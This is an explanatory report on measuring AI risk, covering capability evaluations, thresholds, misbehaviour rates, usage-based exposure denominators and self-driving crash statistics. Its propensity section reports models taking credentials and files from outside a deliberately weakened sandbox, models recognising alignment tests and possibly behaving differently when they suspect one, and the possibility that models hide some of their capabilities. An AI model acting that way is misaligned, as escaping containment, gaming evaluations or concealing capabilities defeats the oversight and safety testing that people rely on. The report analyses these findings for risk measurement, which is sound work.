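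The skills that METR tests are as useful for repairing a hospital's software as for attacking it, so a long time horizon is not a hazard in itself, but it suggests which dangerous abilities are worth testing for next. It is also a poor guide to how well models do work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They did improve on the design task, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Claude Opus 5.5.

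### A biology and chemistry exercise

Judgement matters a great deal in weapons research, and Anthropic's 2026 testing of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how evaluators try to measure it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Participants had 16 hours to produce a research report with the model's help. Sixteen worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths. Graders scored the reports on criteria that included feasibility, and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model.

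Their estimate was 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the bacteriophage participants and 14 of the rare-earth participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report produced with this or any earlier model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best report overall came from a team of phage experts. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

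Time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, but feasibility stayed low, and a plan that would otherwise have taken three weeks to write is of little use to a terrorist if it wouldn't work. Time saved is also a grader's opinion rather than a measurement. However, the teams had significant operational problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model, so a better set-up might have produced better reports.

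Anthropic decided the model had not reached the next danger level for biology. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Why thresholds make a bad hazard count

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer concludes a model needs stronger precautions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, "with some uncertainty".

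The number of thresholds that models have crossed is easy to chart, but it is a poor measure of hazard. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 all fall short of CB-2, so the biology count did not change between September and November 2026, even though the estimated time saved rose from 8.4 working days with Opus 5.5 to 15 with Mythos 5.2. A later model that only just reached CB-2 would raise the count by one, even if it were only a small improvement.

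Each crossing would also count the same, however bad the consequences. Helping a beginner make a known chemical agent could kill many people, and helping to design a new pathogen could conceivably kill far more. Automating AI research is a different sort of danger, because its effects depend on what the faster research produces.

Companies also set different thresholds. OpenAI has used levels called "High" and "Critical", which don't correspond one-to-one with Anthropic's, so an industry-wide count of crossings adds together thresholds that aren't equivalent. Companies revise their thresholds as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. A revision can change the count even when the models stay the same.

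Even when a threshold is numerical, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed, so a count of crossed thresholds depends on whose judgment it uses. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress, relative to the fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much. In September 2026 the company saw no sustained doubling. In early November it wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR, which had access to inside information, then estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's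 decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

Thresholds are still useful for their original purpose of tying a developer's precautions to what its models can do. The underlying results (days saved, feasibility scores and time horizons) are better for tracking a hazard over time.

### What models can do and what they tend to do

Propensity is how often a system that can do something harmful does it when given the chance. It matters most for accidents and for AI agents acting against instructions, where no human attacker is involved. A model can become more capable and better behaved at the same time, as the newest Claude models seem to have done.

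Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which it had deliberately made easier to escape. It then counted the scenarios in which a model used passwords, keys or files from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, released in June, did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Capability rose over the same months. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable on tasks with checkable answers than Fable 5.1, which is itself newer than Mythos 5.

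That is a nearly thirteenfold fall in the rate of one kind of misbehaviour. It would lower r in the formula for expected harm, though a thirteenfold rise in the number of comparable opportunities would cancel it out. The 3.1% does not predict the rate in ordinary use, because real sandboxes are harder to leave and most real work includes no such temptation.

One low score also does not mean that a model is safer in every respect, so propensity has to be measured separately for each behaviour. In other Anthropic tests, run without the extra safeguards the company uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

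The bigger difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its behaviour. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

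To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that the 96% applied to Anthropic's sandbox test and that the model never misbehaved when it suspected a test. All of the misbehaviour behind the 3.1% rate would then come from the other 4% of scenarios, and the model would have misbehaved in about 78% of those. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% whether or not the model suspected a test. Real behaviour could even be better than the test result, if a model misbehaves more in tests because it assumes that nothing is at stake.

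Anthropic has some evidence on the link between a model's suspicion that it is being tested and its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which an investigator used special tools to examine the model's internal activity and a judge scored the findings. The findings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much those choices changed, or even in which direction.

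Opus 5.5 had almost the same low sandbox rate as Mythos 5.2 but a lower awareness score, so the latest rise in awareness probably didn't bring the rate down. However, the rate and the score come from different tests, and Opus 5.5 was also often aware of being tested. The improvement since June is probably real, but its size outside the laboratory is unknown.

### From a test score to an incident rate

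For deliberate misuse, a rough chain connects the two:

Incidents per session = share of sessions with harmful intent × share that get past the safeguards × share in which the model succeeds × share that get past the victim's defences

A capability evaluation with safeguards off measures only the third of these factors, how often the model succeeds. As an invented example, suppose that 20 sessions in a million have harmful intent, 5% of those get past the safeguards, the model succeeds in half of the sessions that get through, and the victims' defences stop 90% of the resulting attacks. The result is 0.05 incidents per million sessions. If a new model succeeds every time, but better safeguards let through 1% of harmful sessions, the model's success rate doubles while the incident rate falls by 60%, to 0.02 per million.

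Anthropic's most powerful models illustrate how access could affect incident rates. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Their incident rates could still differ widely, since vetting should reduce harmful intent among Mythos users and blocking software should stop many harmful uses of Fable.

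The factors also influence one another. A more capable model may attract more criminals, or get past defences that stopped its predecessor. If someone steals a model, or the developer publishes it for download, people can run it without the developer's blocking software.

Critics argue that evaluations exaggerate even the capabilities they measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In real work, models could handle tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes long at Google, with an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam is an investor and author, but OpenAI has also reported that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

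This is a strong objection to reading a time horizon as the length of office work that AI can take over, but it offers less reassurance about danger. Some harmful tasks are more like METR's tasks than like office work. An intruder, for example, knows at once whether a password has worked. An attacker may also need only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts will succeed at least once 88% of the time. Attempts by the same model are not fully independent, however. GPT-5 failed repeatedly on a third of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that repeated attempts help against some targets but not others.

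Evaluations can also understate danger. Evaluators may allow too little computation, choose clumsy tools or miss a technique that users discover months later. Models might also hide some of what they can do. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation the possibility that the company's models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. A success is therefore much more informative than a failure, because it proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask.

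Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

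## How exposure is measured from usage statistics

Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator, and the most readily available figures are those AI companies publish about their own products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese version of its summary of a September developer conference, reports 1.2 billion users in total. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's chatbot app had passed a billion monthly users by late October.

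Most of the billion people who use chatbots are in no danger from accidents like a coding agent deleting the wrong files. Dividing the number of such accidents by all chatbot users would give a low rate, which would fall further if more people started using chatbots for unrelated tasks such as finding recipes.

### Choosing the denominator

The right denominator for a rate of harm is the number of opportunities for that harm to occur. Mengesha and colleagues include these opportunities in their question, asking how many harmful events happen in a given period among specified subjects with a specified opportunity for harm. In their chatbot study, they counted only conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm as opportunities.

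The researchers found no complete public count of such conversations, so they estimated it from published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They took the roughly 18% who were in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to include other chatbots. By this estimate, weekly American chatbot users rose from about 34 million to 243 million over the same period. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to 243 million people gives about 365,000 conversations a week.

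Because the 0.15% is fixed, this estimate of exposure grows only as fast as the number of users. If people in distress turned to chatbots more often as the products became familiar, the estimate would not include that increase. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. For some harms they recommend giving no estimate, for example when the highest plausible figure is more than a hundred times the lowest.

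### Users and messages

A user count measures how many people a product reaches. *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 三易生活, reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. In OpenAI's regional statistics, a person counts as active if they sent a message in the past seven days, so someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot for hours every night. Google's monthly count also includes people who open the app once a month, so the two totals aren't comparable. They can't be added together either, because many people probably use both products.

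Product definitions change too. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported over 2 million weekly users of Codex, its agent for coding and office work. By September the figure was more than 35 million, but it combined Codex with a newer product, ChatGPT Work.

The people left out of usage statistics may account for much of the harm. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) excludes users under 18 from its regional figures, although most of the high-profile suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involved teenagers. Its analysis of changes in use over time also excludes banned users, who presumably include some of the people misusing ChatGPT.

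Message counts reflect increases in use per person, which user counts miss. The same OpenAI analysis found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to PPC Land, and its weekly volume had grown more than sixfold in a year.

A more recent study, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), covers business customers. Between April and November 2026, total requests per active business user rose 1.4-fold, while requests to the most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold, as Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). A count of all messages would show little of this shift towards more capable models.

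A message can also ask for much more work than it used to. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers and outside academics used a language model to estimate how long Codex requests would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. An agent has many more chances to make a damaging mistake on a task that would take a person a day than when fixing one line of code.

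One advantage of messages is that researchers can sort them by purpose. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) gives the latest share of practical advice as 28.1%. Those messages would be a better starting point for studying bad advice than all messages. For fake images, the closest published category is multimedia, which also includes analysing and finding images. It rose to 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026.

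OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) divides consumers' work-related use into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials. Researchers could use these data to calculate an incident rate for each activity, but only if they sorted incidents into the same categories.

### Tokens and spending

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Token counts include text that no person types or reads, such as the text an agent reads and writes while carrying out a request. Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By October, customers' software was sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, which lets outside programs use its models.

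Token counts can rise without any increase in the opportunity for harm. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it may use many times more tokens than an older model on the same question. Agents may reread the same files and instructions at every step. OpenAI reports that the median active user in its research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median in its legal department 13 times as many. The opportunities for harm are unlikely to have grown as much.

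A small group of heavy users also accounts for much of the total usage. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of all individual users' tokens. Among users in organisations, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

The gap between companies is widening as well. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top tenth of business customers generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as customers in the middle in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June. For accidents involving coding agents, tokens are probably a better denominator than users, because they reflect where the agents are working. Tokens are a poor denominator for harmful medical advice, which may take only a sentence.

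Business spending shows how much companies are willing to pay to rely on AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the growth in companies' spending on the most advanced AI at over 300% in 2025. But spending depends on price as well as use. If prices halve and use doubles, spending stays the same while exposure doubles. If companies switch to a more expensive model for the same work, spending rises with no extra exposure.

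Spending figures also exclude people who use AI for free. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, it had just over 50 million subscribers. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model developers to track each customer's use directly. They also combine several usage series into one index so that no single measure determines the result.

### Running time and permissions

Exposure to agents can also be measured by the hours they spend working. On 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That was 88% more than in early April. Outside the company, running time at the 99th percentile grew more slowly over the period studied, by about 25% among organisations' users and 50% among individuals. About two-thirds of outside users never had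 two agents working at once. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, so their figures suggest how agents might be used later rather than how they are typically used now.

Running time is a reasonable measure of how long agents work without close supervision. But slow models and time spent waiting for programs to finish inflate it, and faster chips could shorten it without reducing how many actions an agent takes.

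How much harm an agent could do in an hour depends on its permissions. An agent that can only read a folder can't delete it, however long it runs, while one with access to a bank account could send a payment to the wrong person in seconds.

The available statistics give only indirect evidence of what agents are permitted to do. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI also reports that each week 21% of active users at the leading firms use plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. Some plugins connect an agent to company data and let it take actions, but the percentages don't distinguish a plugin that lets an agent look up a customer's address from one that lets it email every customer. A count of consequential actions, such as payments sent or files deleted, would be a much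 better denominator.

### How the choice can reverse a trend

These measures have grown at very different speeds. For the table's October 2025 figures, the sources are OpenAI (2025) for its own products, Google (2025) for its API and PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads* for the Gemini app. (Despite that headline, the article gives 650 million as the number of monthly active users. Downloads would include people who had installed the app and never opened it again.)

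| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 1.5-fold |
| Gemini app monthly users | 650 million (October 2025) | 1 billion (October 2026) | 1.5-fold |
| OpenAI API tokens per minute | 6 billion (October 2025) | 15 billion (earlier in 2026) | 2.5-fold |
| Google API tokens per minute | 7 billion (October 2025) | 32 billion (October 2026) | 4.6-fold |
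| All Google tokens per month | 480 trillion (May 2025) | 3.2 quadrillion (May 2026) | 6.7-fold |

Suppose that incidents involving Google's models tripled between October 2025 and October 2026 (an invented figure). Incidents per Gemini app user would have nearly doubled, while incidents per API token would have fallen by about a third. A critic of Google could accurately quote the first rate and the company the second. Analysts can guard against this selective reporting by choosing a denominator that fits the harm before they know whether the rate will rise or fall.

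The app and the API serve different customers, which may explain part of the gap. But the measures can also diverge within a single product. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled since the release of a new model, while the tokens it processed each week had grown fivefold.

Comparisons between industries also depend on the measure. In OpenAI's business data, arts and entertainment companies lead in ChatGPT adoption, manufacturers use ChatGPT most intensively, and professional and scientific firms lead in Codex adoption. If each industry had the same number of incidents, the choice of measure would determine which industry looked most dangerous.

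### When the mix of uses changes

Even with a sensible denominator, an average rate can rise while each type of use becomes safer. In the following invented example, people use an AI product for ordinary chat and for agent work, and the denominator is the number of tasks.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: incidents per million tasks | 10 | 8 |
| Agents: incidents per million tasks | 100 | 80 |
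| Agents' share of tasks | 5% | 30% |
| Overall: incidents per million tasks | 14.5 | 29.6 |

The overall rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of tasks. In the first year it is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, and in the second it is 0.70 × 8 + 0.30 × 80 = 29.6. The rates for chat and agent work both fell by 20%, but the overall rate roughly doubled because agent work is ten times as risky as chat and its share of tasks rose from 5% to 30%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

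To separate the two effects, an analyst can calculate what the overall rate would have been if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. With agents still at 5% of tasks, the second year's rates would give 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 80 = 11.6, which is 20% lower than in the first year. Demographers adjust death rates for age in a similar way, so that a country doesn't look unhealthy just because its people are old.

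The unadjusted figure of 29.6 is still correct, because incidents would double if the number of tasks stayed the same. But this does not mean that the developer had made its products less safe.

Whether risk appears to rise also depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose a chat task does 6 minutes' worth of human work and an agent task does 2 hours' worth. Agents would then have half as many incidents per hour of work as chat, and the overall rate would fall from about 74 to 44 incidents per million hours. For the same incidents, risk would double per task but fall by about 40% per hour of work.

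Few published figures would allow this adjustment for real incidents, but usage studies confirm that the mix is changing. Among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, for example, the average share of tokens that came from Codex rose fivefold in the first half of 2026, to 26.8%.

### People who never use the system

AI systems can harm people who have never used them. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video may have no account with any AI company, and a job applicant may not know that software rejected the application. The number of users is often almost useless for measuring these people's exposure. If a recruiter uses one account to screen 5,000 applicants this year and 50,000 next year, the number of users stays at one while exposure rises tenfold.

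| Who is exposed | Possible harm | A suitable denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Unfair rejection | Applications that software screens |
| Patients | Missed diagnosis | Scans that software reads |
| People in police photo databases | Wrongful arrest | Facial recognition searches |
| Pedestrians | Injury by a self-driving car | Miles driven |
| People with photos or recordings online | Impersonation | People whom fraudsters or abusers target |
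| Owners of computer systems | Intrusion | Attempted attacks |

The first four have a natural unit that an employer, hospital, police force or car company could record, even if it doesn't publish the total. The last two depend on what an attacker chooses to do. Almost anyone with a public photo could be impersonated in a deepfake, so that number hardly changes from year to year, but the number of people actually targeted might change a great deal.

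Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem with voice-clone fraud, in which a criminal imitates someone's voice to get money from a relative or employer. They could identify a trend only by using a broad population as the denominator instead of the people fraudsters had targeted, and they call this denominator "rather weak". A rate per resident still helps a government estimate how likely its citizens are to lose money, but it can't show whether fraudsters are making more calls or whether each call is more likely to succeed.

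### Why misuse has no natural denominator

The ideal denominator for the rate of deliberate misuse would be the number of attempts, but attackers don't report them and victims may not notice the ones that fail. Total use of AI is a poor substitute because it is mostly by people who don't intend to harm anyone.

Suppose AI-assisted frauds rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year while sessions with AI products rise from 1 billion to 4 billion. The number of frauds per session halves. But if fraudsters make 10,000 attempts in each year, their success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, which means their tools have improved or their victims' defences have weakened. If attempts instead rise from 10,000 to 40,000, the success rate halves to 5%, and the main change is that there are more attacks. These cases call for different responses, but they can't be told apart using only the number of frauds and sessions.

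For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Public access to models capable of hacking may increase the number of potential attackers, but it doesn't show how many of them carry out attacks.

AI companies could help measure exposure by publishing how many harmful requests they detect. This count would only roughly indicate the number of attempts to cause harm, because one fraudster might rephrase a blocked request fifty times, and a better detector would find more requests even if the number of fraudsters stayed the same. It would also leave out criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers.

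Surveys can reach some people whom attackers failed to fool. Researchers could estimate both the number of attempts and the success rate by regularly asking a sample of the public whether anyone had tried to deceive them with a cloned voice and whether they had lost money. Some people would never realise that a cloned voice was fake, and others would wrongly blame AI for an ordinary scam. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a crude estimate of how many people attackers target would be useful to governments.

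## Self-driving cars, where miles driven give a rate

Unlike misuse of AI, driving has a natural denominator, the number of miles driven. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles once a year. Dividing collisions by miles gives a rate, and researchers can also check the news-based databases against the collision reports.

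Abraham and colleagues made that check with a method borrowed from public health. Epidemiologists often work with late and patchy case reports, so they sort an outbreak into phases even when they can't tell how many people are ill. The researchers proposed six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has observed an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
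2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use of the system.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have lowered their rate and severity.
6. Rare, mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

Each phase calls for a different response, from simple monitoring to audits and enforcement.

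### News reports against collision records

The researchers took 75 self-driving incidents from AIID, covering July 2014 to February 2025. They assigned each month to a phase using two numbers: how far its incident count was from the average, and whether counts had been rising over three months. They then did the same with California's collision reports and compared the results from January 2019 onwards. (The paper counts 85 months in this overlap, although its dates span only 74.)

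AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123), with one accounting for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, because allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifications achieve:

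κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months and the official record was never in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, so agreement was still poor.

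The method also works poorly on sparse data. AIID averaged only 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so a single incident put a month above average, and no month could fall into either of the "rare" phases.

The state's collision records and the AIID-based measure of risk moved in opposite directions after an accident in October 2023. A car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise suspended operations, and its recorded collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID-based measure rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage.

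They conclude that people who know the industry have to interpret the data. In a demonstration, they used AIID reports to identify three turning points, which were Waymo's first listed incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven. This assumption is plausible, but it already contains much of the answer to whether the cars are becoming safer.

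### A decline that could be chance

The researchers also had mileage data for December 2020 to November 2024. AIID recorded 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles in that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents per month barely changed, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 each month. Over four years, that would be a drop of about 1.1, or about two-thirds of the average rate.

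However, the decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, random variation would produce a trend at least this steep, in either direction, about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues take the figures as a sign that the growth of self-driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The data are consistent with that reading but also with a constant rate.

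The incidents and miles also cover different driving. The incidents come from several jurisdictions, but the miles come only from California. The California Department of Motor Vehicles does not require these mileage reports from companies operating under deployment permits, so the total leaves out commercial robotaxi trips. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites company figures of about 18.5 million driverless miles for Waymo in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, an average of about 1.5 million a month. The state's total never exceeded 1.05 million miles in a month. The missing miles make the later rates look too high, so the true rate may have fallen faster than the estimate.

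### Crashes per mile, by severity

Better rates come from combining federal crash reports with the mileage that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes voluntarily. In the table, the figures for 271.3 million miles are from Waymo, and the others are from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. All the miles are driverless, meaning no human driver was in the car. The human rates are for the areas where Waymo operates.

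| Type of crash | Driving covered | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury | 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Any injury | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
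| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row rests on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

Waymo's rate also seems to be falling. After 71.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had been in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. The total is now about 80, so Waymo had about 46 more of these crashes over the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, though Waymo's mix of cities has changed and its way of counting may have too.

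The table below shows Waymo's exposure, crash rate and severity, derived from the yearly crash rates and counts in the IIHS study. The share of crashes with a known injury serves as a rough measure of severity.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (driverless miles) | 9.1 million | 39.8 million | 4.4 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.75 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Share of crashes with a known injury | 38% | 17% | 0.45 |
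| Injury crashes | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |

Waymo's police-reportable crashes nearly tripled, from 16 to 47, because its cars drove over four times as far. The crash rate per mile fell, and a smaller share of crashes injured someone. There were so few crashes that chance could explain the declines in rate and severity, but not the growth in exposure.

Waymo's crash rate fell by 37% in Phoenix and 42% in San Francisco, but by only 33% overall, partly because a larger share of the driving had shifted to San Francisco, where the rate is higher.

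### Crashes that human drivers don't report

Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, so a self-driving car that scraped its underside while entering a car park could count as a crash. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Comparing every reported contact with police records would therefore make self-driving cars look much more dangerous than they are.

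Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't include this adjustment.

Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the self-driving side. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%). These judgments are subjective, but they fit the federal data, which show evidence of police involvement for 68% of the "yes" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. Counting every "maybe" as reportable made Waymo's record look worse.

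Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas IIHS used police reports from the whole urban area. The two methods also count Waymo's own injury crashes differently. Waymo's method puts its rate in the city 90% below the human rate, and the IIHS method puts it 76% below. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

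### Comparable roads and empty cars

Both comparisons exclude motorways, but ordinary streets differ too. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets, their crashes should be milder for reasons unrelated to the software. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to check this. Waymo's human benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. The cities where Waymo operates get little snow, so the results may not carry over to snowy cities such as Minneapolis.

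About half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes involved a car with nobody inside, which complicates the severity figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are down by about as much as its injury crashes. That is a good argument against empty seats explaining most of the difference. Fewer people in cars also means fewer people hurt, which is a real benefit unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic.

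Whether a car was towed is a worse guide to severity, because companies tow self-driving cars that can't resume driving on their own, even after minor damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or roughly one per 45 million. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's record is therefore very weak evidence on whether its cars are less likely to kill than human drivers are.

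At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo still considers that too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

For other companies, even the basic crash rate is missing, because US rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage for these comparisons. Jang instead compared types of crash, which doesn't require mileage. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The mix of crash types helps to show what goes wrong but not how often, since a company whose cars crashed ten times as often could have the same mix.

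### What chatbots and agents lack

A fixed definition of a crash, a legal duty to report crashes and a count of miles made it possible to separate exposure from danger for Waymo. The definition changed in June 2025, when the federal damage threshold rose, so a later drop in minor crashes could come from the new rule. Comparisons across that date are more reliable for crashes that caused injuries or deployed airbags.

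In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the same conditions apply to any AI system in use. Data collected for regulators can reveal failures, but comparing systems also requires their definitions, exposure and operating conditions to match.

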